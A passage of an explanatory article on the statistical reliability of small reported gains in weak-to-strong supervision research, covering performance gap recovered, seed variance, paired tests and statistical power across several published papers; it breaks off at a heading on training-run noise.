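# How Reliable Are Small Reported Gains in Weak-to-Strong Supervision Research?

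## The weak-to-strong experiment and the claims drawn from it

Weak-to-strong supervision is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers take a large language model that could do a task well, train it on answers from a smaller, less capable model, and measure how much of its ability the large model shows despite the errors in those answers. The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Companies train their models largely on human judgements of the models' output, and those judgements stop being useful once people can no longer tell good output from bad. The experiment reproduces that situation with two models, and researchers can score the results exactly because they have the correct answers, which they withhold from the large model.

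Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and tried it on language tasks, chess puzzles and the data behind ChatGPT. In an accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI released code and opened a $10 million grant programme for alignment research. Many papers since then have proposed better ways to train the large model, often reporting gains of one to a few percentage points of accuracy over the plain method. A gain of that size may come from the new method, but it could also come from a lucky run, more careful tuning or a poor baseline.

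### The three steps

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with correct answers (the ground truth) in half, keeping examples that share a question or a premise in the same half. They then finetune a small pretrained model, which means they train it further on one particular task, using one half of the data and its correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions for the other half become the training labels for the next step. On the language tasks these are soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a plain yes.

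Next, the researchers finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half, using only the supervisor's predictions as labels. Finally, they finetune another copy of the same pretrained model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task under perfect supervision. The researchers score all three models against ground truth on the same test set.

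The simplest way to train the student is naive finetuning, the usual baseline in this literature. It uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from the label. This loss does not account for some labels being wrong.

OpenAI's models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing scores 50%. The models also had to find the best move in chess puzzles and, in reward modeling, predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Companies use such predictions to steer chatbots during training.

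### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible.

In a small image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, as the supervisor. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, and the same vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was 41.5%.

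The team also trained a second student on a smaller vision model. It scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The less accurate student has the higher PGR because its gap was narrower. When two methods share a supervisor and a ceiling, the difference between their PGRs equals the difference between their accuracies divided by the gap. One point of accuracy therefore adds about 5 points of PGR for the larger vision model and about 14 for the smaller one, and PGR magnifies chance fluctuations in accuracy by the same factor.

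Papers also differ in which scores they put into the fraction. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, computes PGR from the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area measures how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" score whose zero point is the student's score before any training, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor's score. In one of the paper's experiments, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the naively finetuned student 74.7% and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. Naive finetuning therefore had a recovery score of 12%. That score would be 83% if the zero point were the supervisor's score.

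### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known attempt to improve on naive finetuning is the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 paper. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student with better knowledge than its supervisor should sometimes overrule a label, and they changed the loss to allow it:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), s(x))

Here x is a training example, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and CE is cross-entropy. The left-hand term is the naive finetuning loss, which pulls the student towards the weak label. The right-hand term pulls the student towards s(x), the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and when α is 0 the formula reduces to naive finetuning.

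The sum is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · s(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an example a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.5, the blended label is 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the training step does not push the student to switch to the supervisor's answer.

Two further details keep the student from reinforcing its own early mistakes. The team raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also reset the rounding threshold in each batch of examples so that exactly half the answers became yes. Without a safeguard like this, a student could satisfy the right-hand term by giving the same answer to everything. The threshold works because the researchers had balanced the datasets beforehand, so it uses information about the correct answers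 that naive finetuning does not. They report that the threshold made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few.

### What the 2023 experiments found

On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap through naive finetuning alone. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on reward modeling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

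The confidence loss produced the paper's most striking improvement, raising median PGR over the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. OpenAI described the resulting model as somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in ability. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and OpenAI said the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

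Burns and colleagues scored their methods against ground truth many times during development, which favours methods that happen to suit the test data. To limit this, they tuned settings only on smaller models and eight datasets, and kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development. Their 55-point gain in median PGR came on a model that played no part in the tuning, and it is far larger than the gains later papers usually report.

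These figures are three years old and the models that produced them are obsolete, but researchers still use the measure. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents try to raise PGR on two small open Qwen models, after two of its researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap.

### Three claims of different difficulty

Papers in this field make three kinds of claim, often in the same abstract:

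- the student beats its supervisor;
- a new training method beats naive finetuning;
- a new training method beats other new methods.

*Trust Functions* contains a comparison for each. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each weak label is correct, and then train the student only on the labels that it trusts most. They tested this on eight students and averaged accuracy over five question-answering benchmarks. Their "naive" baseline trains on weak labels picked at random. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, fall out as follows:

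| Comparison | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning minus supervisor | 5.9 | 26 | 33.4 |
| Trust filtering minus naive finetuning | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Trust filtering minus its best rival | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a lead of 26 points, but it could explain a lead of 0.6 points. The doubt about small gains concerns leads like the latter, between training methods.

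The claim that students beat their supervisors also has broad support. Burns and colleagues saw it in nearly every combination of task and model size, and EleutherAI found it on all 21 datasets that left room for a difference, though its tests of improved methods were much less clear. Theory explains why it should happen. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse simple linear students and show that a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 when the supervisors' largest error lies outside what the student can represent and 6 when it lies inside. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a simple type of two-layer network and derive conditions under which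 the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, and others under which the student does not improve on its supervisor at all.

Experiments have found some limits to the effect. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with hundreds of snapshots of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at successive stages of pretraining. Only the later snapshots beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues made copying the supervisor trivial by adding its answer to the text of every question, and average PGR under naive finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

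Beating the supervisor can also be easy. In six of the eight comparisons in *Trust Functions*, the student was a larger model than the supervisor and outscored it by at least 16 points before any training. Some of OpenAI's chess students did worse after training on very weak labels than the same model did without finetuning. PGR does not show this because its formula leaves out the untrained model's score. Li and Cai prove that, for students with several supervisors, there are three separate results, none of which implies another: beating the combined labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels.

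### The choices behind one reported number

A table entry such as "87.1" is the result of running a method with one particular series of choices. The researchers make some of these choices, and a random number generator makes the rest. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices.

| Choice | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Data split | Which examples train the supervisor and which ones it labels |
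| Supervisor's seed | The supervisor's score and every weak label |
| Student's seed | The order of the student's training examples and the starting values of any new layers |
| Ceiling's seed | The upper end of the PGR scale |
| Stopping point | Which version of the student takes the test |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, and extras such as α |
| Test items | Which questions happen to be on the test |
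| Prompt | The wording of the task and the rule for reading off an answer |

The supervisor's seed deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a different seed gives a supervisor with different mistakes, and so a different training set for every student that learns from it. The choice of when to stop training can also decide the result, because students often improve at first and then decline as they begin to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop by the student's agreement with held-out weak labels. Stopping by ground truth would have added about 10 points of PGR, but it would have used answers that the student is not supposed to have.

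How much each choice matters varies from task to task. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several of them separately on five tasks, two of which involved finetuning BERT. They retrained each model 200 times per source of variation, changing only that source. Drawing a new sample of the data moved the scores most. A new random initialization generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as a new order of training examples. Repeating the search for good settings added, on average, as much variance as initialization did. The total was of the same order as the improvements reported in published papers on those tasks.

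In other studies, variation between training seeds can be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of finetuned language models, reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark and roughly twice as much variation from retraining with new seeds. The author had previously assumed this variation was zero when comparing training recipes.

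### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the value that an unlimited supply of similar test questions would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for n independent questions with right and wrong answers as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above. If researchers repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

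*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. Chance in which questions were chosen gives the number of correct answers a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that the second model is better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

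A paired comparison can measure the difference between two models more precisely with the same test. Wang compares this to exams. A student who scores 60% on last year's paper may be no better than one who scores 50% on this year's, because the papers may differ in difficulty. If both sit the same paper, its difficulty can't explain the gap. Suppose two student models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700 and both wrong on 200, while only A is right on 60 and only B on 40. A leads by 76% to 74%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference, so the 2-point lead could easily be luck. A paired analysis, based on the 100 questions that only one model got right, gives a standard error of 1.0 point, and the confidence interval just excludes zero.

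Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one for each answer they kept, and a model that misunderstands the question tends to get several of them wrong together. A thousand such items therefore provide less information than a thousand separate questions. Miller recommends computing standard errors that treat related items as a cluster. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

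The significance tests marked in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' main table are paired, but they compare trust filtering with training on ground truth, not with rival methods. In five of eight cases the difference was not significant, and the paper calls such results "near-lossless". This doesn't show that the two perform equally well, because a test with a small enough sample would find no significant difference between almost any two students.

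A paired test on questions has another limit when researchers train each student only once. It can show that one trained student is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because another seed might reverse the order. Wang therefore distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model, which includes training seeds and the number of training steps. Researchers cannot measure the question noise by rerunning training on a fixed test, or average out the noise between training runs by using a larger test. To compare methods, they have to train with each one several times. They can pair these runs too, by giving both methods the same weak labels and the same order of examples in each repetition.

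## What published comparisons report: gain sizes, seeds and test sets

Training every method several times is expensive, and only some researchers do it. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 each propose a new way to learn from weak labels, compare it with naive finetuning in several settings and describe the experiments in detail. They show a range of practices, but not how common each one is, because they are not a random sample.

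Trust filtering (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) discards labels that are probably wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) lets the student replace some weak labels with its own answers. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies supervisors trained on a different kind of data than the student sees. Its method, RAVEN, gives the student several supervisors and learns how much to weight each one.

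In the table below, a setting is one combination of task, supervisor and student. Gains are in percentage points, and each cell gives the median over the settings, with the smallest and largest values in brackets. The best rival is the highest-scoring alternative in each setting, counting naive finetuning as an alternative. For images, the comparison covers only methods with at most three supervisors.

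| Paper and task | Settings | Gain over naive finetuning | Gain over best rival | Training runs | Test items | Spread or test of the gain | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues: question answering | 6 | 2.6 (2.5 to 5.4) | 1.0 (0.1 to 2.4) | Not stated | Not stated | None | Default settings |
| Yao and colleagues: reward modeling | 12 | Bar charts only | Bar charts only | 3 | 4,000 | Standard deviation | Same settings for every loss |
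| Jeon and colleagues: images | 4 | 4.8 (1.1 to 6.0) | 1.7 (−0.4 to 2.8) | 10 | Not stated | Standard deviation | Search for each method |
| Jeon and colleagues: text | 7 | 0.4 (0.2 to 2.5) | 0.3 (0.1 to 2.4) | 3 | Not stated | Standard deviation in 4 settings | Search for each method |
| Jeon and colleagues: preference training | 3 | 2.5 (2.1 to 2.7) | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.2) | Not stated | 1,000 for harmlessness | None | Search for each method |
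| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: question answering | 8 | 1.5 (1.0 to 6.2) | 0.6 (−0.2 to 2.5) | Not stated | Not stated | None | Same settings for every student |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: mathematics | 5 | 0.7 (0.6 to 8.1) | 0.7 (0.1 to 6.8) | Not stated | 500 in one setting | None | Same settings for every student |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: chess | 8 | 4.3 (2.7 to 8.4) | 1.5 (−1.5 to 6.0) | Not stated | Over 5,000 | None | Same settings for every student |

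Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸⁸ for a difference of 11.7 points on chess puzzles between trust filtering and training on ground truth. If they used an exact paired test, a p-value that small implies a test set of at least about 5,000 puzzles.

Across the 41 settings with published numbers, the new method beats naive finetuning every time, and by at least one point in 33 of them. It also beats the best rival in 38, but in 21 of the 41 it leads that rival by less than a point or falls behind. Whether an experiment can detect a gain that small depends on the number of test items and training runs, and most rows of the table omit at least one of these numbers.

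The best-rival column tends to understate a new method's gain, because luck helps determine which rival scores highest. If six rivals are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points above their true level on average. Selective publication has the opposite effect, because researchers seldom write papers about methods that lose to naive finetuning.

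### The selective method in detail

Lang and colleagues use Qwen-14B as the student. They first train it on ARC, a dataset of science questions with known answers, to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. On the weakly labelled data, they then replace the weak label with the student's own answer wherever its predicted probability of being correct exceeds 0.8. For the other questions, they combine the weak label with the labels of similar questions, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

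They tested the method on three datasets with two supervisors, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. These are the accuracies with the Qwen supervisor, in percent:

| Dataset | Naive finetuning | Best rival | Selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 88.10 | 89.60 | 90.60 | 93.40 |
| BoolQ | 80.85 | 83.33 | 83.39 | 89.91 |
| CosmosQA | 81.37 | 82.95 | 83.85 | 89.72 |

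The lead of 0.06 points on BoolQ amounts to six more correct answers per 10,000 questions. Lang and colleagues write that their method "significantly outperforms" every baseline, but they report no significance test or error bars. They do not state how many times they trained each model or how many items they tested it on.

All 18 SciQ scores in the two main results tables are multiples of 0.1%, as expected if each came from a single run on 1,000 items. If so, the one-point lead on SciQ is a difference of ten correct answers. But three SciQ scores for variants of the method (89.86, 89.98 and 90.23) are not multiples of 0.1, so the number of runs remains uncertain.

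Lang and colleagues also tried replacing ARC with other datasets in the first step. With Winogrande, a test of common sense, the method scores 89.80 on SciQ and 82.99 on BoolQ. With CosmosQA, it scores 90.70 and 83.20. The choice of dataset changes the SciQ score by up to 0.9 points, almost as much as the method's lead over the best rival. On BoolQ, the method beats the best rival only with ARC.

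ARC also supplies correct answers, which naive finetuning lacks, although they are for a different dataset. To test how much these answers help, one variant trains the student on the ARC task alongside the unchanged weak labels. This raises accuracy over naive finetuning by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. The full method gains about 2.5 points on each dataset, so most of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ comes from the extra training rather than from selecting labels.

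The ranking of the rival methods is also unstable. On SciQ, a loss with an adaptive weight is the best rival when Qwen is the supervisor, but it comes last when GPT-2 is the supervisor, 3.9 points behind naive finetuning. Across the six settings, five different methods rank as the best rival. Repeated runs would show whether each of them suits a particular task and supervisor or whether much of the order is luck.

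### What a reported spread covers

Jeon and colleagues ran their main image experiments ten times. In three of the four, the supervisors learned from photographs taken in some places or periods and then labelled photographs from others. The student was a large vision model on which the team trained only a final classifier. The published standard deviations make it possible to work out a rough standard error for each lead, shown here after the ± sign, by treating the runs as independent:

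| Dataset | Lead over naive finetuning | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 6.0 ± 1.3 | 2.8 ± 1.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 5.8 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 1.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 3.8 ± 1.1 | 1.9 ± 1.1 |

Each of RAVEN's leads over naive finetuning is more than three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, but none of its leads over the best rival reaches two. The leads over the best rival average 2.1 points across the three datasets, with a standard error of 0.8, so the evidence for RAVEN is stronger on the three datasets together than on any one.

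These standard errors are approximate for two reasons. First, Jeon and colleagues reused supervisors across runs to save computing time. The first run has supervisors 1, 2 and 3, the second has 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Neighbouring runs are therefore similar, and ten of them provide less information than ten independent runs. Second, RAVEN and the rival ensembles used the same three supervisors in each run, so a paired comparison could give a smaller standard error. That comparison requires the score of every run, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations.

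Variation between runs differs greatly by task. The standard deviation of the RAVEN student's accuracy was 3.9 points on iWildCam but 0.1 on ImageNet, where supervisors and student saw the same kind of image. It was also about 0.1 in text classification, so three runs are enough to make a 1.2-point lead over the best competing method convincing on that task. The paper gives no standard deviations for three of the seven text settings, where RAVEN led the best competing method by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, or for the preference training experiment. In that experiment, supervisors judged which of two replies was better, the student learned from their judgements, and GPT-4o compared the student's replies from before and after training.

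A standard deviation covers only what the researchers varied. Jeon and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, in a side experiment with distorted photographs and naive finetuning. They ran it in two ways:

- They kept the original AlexNet as the supervisor and divided the data at random five times. On images with an elastic distortion, PGR was 19.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3.
- They gave AlexNet a new final layer and retrained it with five different seeds. On the same distortion, PGR was −1.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

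Both results look precise, but they differ on whether the student improves on its supervisor at all. The supervisor's accuracy had changed only from 40.2% to 38.0%. A reader could not tell from either standard deviation alone that preparing the supervisor differently could change PGR by 21 points.

Averaging over benchmarks can also hide variation. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) proposes a reinforcement-learning method in which a weak model assists the training of a strong one, a different design from training on weak labels. Retraining with a second seed changed the overall score only from 64.2 to 63.9, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the score fell from 56.7 to 50.0, a difference of two answers. On AIME25, which also has 30 problems, it rose from 46.7 to 50.0, a difference of one answer. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread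 across seeds with any confidence.

### How researchers set up the baselines

A new method can gain an advantage when its designers tune it more thoroughly than the methods it is compared with. The four papers handle this differently, and none fully removes the problem.

Jeon and colleagues tuned every method, including the baselines, and chose settings by validation loss. This is the most careful procedure of the four, but it gives some methods more attempts than others. For images, the published ranges contain four learning rates and four training lengths, or 16 combinations. RAVEN has two more settings, the learning rate for the supervisors' weights and the length of a warm-up phase, which bring its total to 192. If the true differences are small, the best of 192 attempts will tend to look better than the best of 16.

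Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and single pass through the data for every loss. Each loss therefore got the same number of attempts, but the shared learning rate may still suit some losses better than others, because different losses produce training steps of different sizes.

Lang and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's published code. Their own method adds four settings, which they kept the same in all experiments, but they do not explain how they chose the values.

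Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained all students on a given task with the same settings and tuned only the design of the network that estimates trust. Some of their choices favour the competing methods. In question answering, for example, they tried three public reward models as filters and reported the best one for each benchmark. In mathematics, they also tested a reward model with 72 billion parameters, which beat trust filtering by 1.3 points in one setting and lost by 0.4 in another. They report it separately because it is much larger than the supervisors, and the comparison table above also omits it.

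Their chess scores involve another kind of selection. They tested each trained student with three ways of generating a move, from always taking the most probable one to sampling freely, and reported the highest of the three accuracies. They did this for every method, so it gives none an obvious advantage, but it raises every score, and by more when the three accuracies differ more.

### Percentages of different things

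The same result can look large or small depending on the unit. Jeon and colleagues report in their abstract that RAVEN beats the alternatives by "over 30%" on tasks with a shift in the data, which is a relative improvement in PGR. For images, average PGR rose from 10.39% with the best three-supervisor rival to 16.09% with RAVEN, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, or 55% in relative terms. Average accuracy rose from 49.70% to 51.54%, an increase of 1.84 points that they describe as a 3.7% improvement.

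Even the 1.84-point lead is uncertain, because that table misstates RAVEN's average accuracy. It prints 51.54%, but the three RAVEN accuracies average 51.97%, which is also the figure in another table in the same paper. Using 51.97% raises the lead to 2.3 points. An arithmetic error of 0.4 points hardly matters when a method leads by ten points, but it is larger than RAVEN's lead over its best rival in most of the text settings.

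Some papers headline their largest gain instead of their typical one. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a series of weak supervisors, each concentrating on the words that the previous ones got wrong, and combine their predictions to label harder questions for the student. They report improvements for the student of up to 3.2% on familiar data and up to 2.4% on questions harder than the supervisors' training data. Across many settings, even a method that does nothing will nearly always show a positive maximum gain by chance. The maximum can also be far above the typical gain, as in the table, where trust filtering's largest gain over naive finetuning in mathematics is 8.1 points and its median gain is 0.7.

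### Consistent direction as evidence

A table of single runs without error bars can still contain good evidence if many of its comparisons favor the same method. Lang and colleagues compared seven methods on three datasets, with two supervisors for each, and their method came first in all six comparisons. If all seven methods were equally good, a particular one would come first on three independent datasets about once in 343 attempts. This calculation counts each dataset only once because its results with the two supervisors may be correlated. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the whole table, although it could easily explain the 0.06-point gain on BoolQ. The calculation doesn't show whether the advantage comes from selecting labels, from the extra ARC training or from well-chosen settings.

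The loss proposed by Yao and colleagues has broader support. Suppose the supervisor gives an example a probability w of being a yes, and the student gives it s. Naive finetuning is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

forward KL = w · ln(w/s) + (1 − w) · ln((1 − w)/(1 − s))

The reverse KL divergence swaps w and s. Both divergences are zero when the student agrees exactly with the supervisor, but reverse KL penalises the student less for being more certain than its supervisor. If the supervisor's probability is 0.7 and the student's is 0.95, forward KL is 0.32 and reverse KL is 0.20. Yao and colleagues expected this to help because a weak supervisor's uncertainty is often uninformative.

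One study compared reverse KL with forward KL on reward modeling, using a harmlessness dataset and a helpfulness dataset. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six pairs of supervisor and student for each dataset. Averaged over three seeds, reverse KL produced the better student in all 12 settings. If each setting were an independent coin flip, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The settings share models and test items, so the real odds are less extreme, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A related loss, reverse cross-entropy, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 settings.

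Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL must beat its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree, provided that the pretrained model can represent the correct answers and only its last layer changes. The theorem does not show that reverse KL beats forward KL. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the student did worse than its supervisor in 2 of the 12 settings.

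The best additional evidence comes from Lang and colleagues, who had no stake in the result. They tested reverse KL as a competing method, on different datasets and with a much larger student. It beat naive finetuning in all six settings, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. A single difference of 0.4 points between two runs would mean very little, but a small real gain over naive finetuning is the most likely explanation for six positive differences, after twelve from another group. Such agreement is not automatic, since the adaptive loss did worse than naive finetuning in four of the same six settings.

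## How large a gain these experiments can detect

An experiment can miss a real gain if chance moves its scores by more than the gain. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real gain of a given size. By convention, researchers call a difference significant at the 5% level if two equally good methods would show a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time, and they consider an experiment adequate if its power is at least 80%. The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at that significance level. Before training any models, researchers can estimate it from the number of test items, the number of training runs and the noise from each.

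### Noise from the test items

Suppose a new method and a baseline each produce one student, and both students answer the same n items. Give an item +1 if only the new method's student is right, −1 if only the baseline's student is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the gain, g. Let d be the share of items on which exactly one student is right. The squared values average d, so the variance per item is d − g², and the standard error of the gain is

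SE = √((d − g²)/n) ≈ √(d/n)

The approximation works because g² is tiny for small gains. With a gain of 2 points, g² is 0.0004, while d might be 0.08.

To be significant, an observed gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, the observed gain would fall short half the time. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

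minimum detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(d/n) = 2.8 · √(d/n)

With 1,000 items and a d of 8%, the standard error is 0.89 points and the minimum detectable gain is 2.5 points. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 6,300 items at the same d. The table gives the minimum detectable gain in points for other cases.

| Test items | d = 3% | d = 8% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
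| 500 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Items needed to detect 1 point | 2,400 | 6,300 | 15,700 |

For comparison, trust filtering's median gain in mathematics was 0.7 points, and the one mathematics test set of known size had 500 problems.

The formula needs a value for d, which weak-to-strong papers do not usually report. It cannot be smaller than the gain or larger than the sum of the two students' error rates. When Lang and colleagues tested their selective method on SciQ with the Qwen supervisor, it scored 90.6% and the best competing method scored 89.6%, so d was between 1% and 19.8%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to narrow this range, using an equation fitted to the predictions of ten other high-scoring language models. The equation implies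 a d of about 7% for accuracies near 90%, and about 11% for accuracies near 83%. Two students that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same weak labels may agree more often than those models did, which would make d smaller.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test. It uses only the items that exactly one of the two students gets right, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. If b of these items favour the new method and c favour the baseline, the difference is significant when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. If the SciQ scores come from single runs on 1,000 items, the selective method's ten-answer lead is significant only if b + c is at most 26. An exact version of the test, which is more reliable with so few items, lowers the limit to 20. The equation of Card and colleagues suggests that b + c is closer to 70.

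Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, apply the same formula to language models before and after compression. They recommend that researchers commit to a number of items and an upper limit on d before running a test, and report b and c afterwards. In their own pilot study, they could not calculate d because they had not kept the answers to individual questions. They therefore could not tell whether their largest difference, 3.2 points over 500 questions, exceeded the minimum detectable gain, which is 2.8 points if d is 5% and 4.0 points if d is 10%.

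A benchmark can also be too small to rank the systems at the top of its leaderboard. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a test set of 322 items on which the top five fine-tuned systems disagree 3.6% of the time on average. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the first and fifth systems.

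Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points under typical assumptions, which implies about 8,700 for 1 point. If the questions come in related groups, the number needed is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the clustered and the naive standard error. Miller measured ratios of 1.10 for a set of English exam questions and 1.88 for a set of school mathematics problems translated into ten languages, so these tests would need about 1.2 and 3.5 times as many questions. These ratios apply to a single model's score, and the ratio for a difference between two students may be smaller because a hard passage lowers both scores.

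On very small test sets, the standard error becomes unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test sets for models with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. If a model answers every question correctly, the usual interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for percentages, and simple Bayesian intervals were accurate at every size. Most weak-to-strong test sets are large enough to avoid this problem for a single score. But a paired comparison depends only on the items that one student gets right and the other gets wrong, and a 1,000-item test with d at 3% has only 30 such items.

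### Power in published language research

Card and colleagues used simulation to find out how often published comparisons had enough test items. In their worked example, the test set has 500 items, the new model is truly 2 points better, and the two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of items. The new model alone is therefore right on 6% of items, and the old model alone on 4%. The simulation draws thousands of artificial test sets with these probabilities and applies McNemar's test to each. Power is the share of these test sets that give a significant result in the right direction, and in this example it is about 25%. With 2,000 items it would be nearly 80%.

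They applied the approach to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding datasets that was then a standard benchmark. For each dataset, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that a test could detect, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record. Some of their results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Test items | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
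|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The typical claimed gain on the three smallest test sets was well below what those sets could reliably detect. Card and colleagues looked at 57 claimed improvements from 14 papers and estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and 51% would have been statistically significant. They had to estimate significance because most of the papers reported no significance test.

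They also checked whether power calculations predict which gains turn out to be significant. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they compared each of 143 submissions with the best earlier one. Based on validation data, 19 were far enough ahead for the comparison on the test data to have 80% power. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test data, about as many as expected. Only three of the other 124 were significantly better.

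Their calculations apply to particular trained models, not training methods. They left out variation between training runs because papers seldom reported it. These comparisons therefore had even less power to detect whether one training method is better than another.

### Noise from training runs

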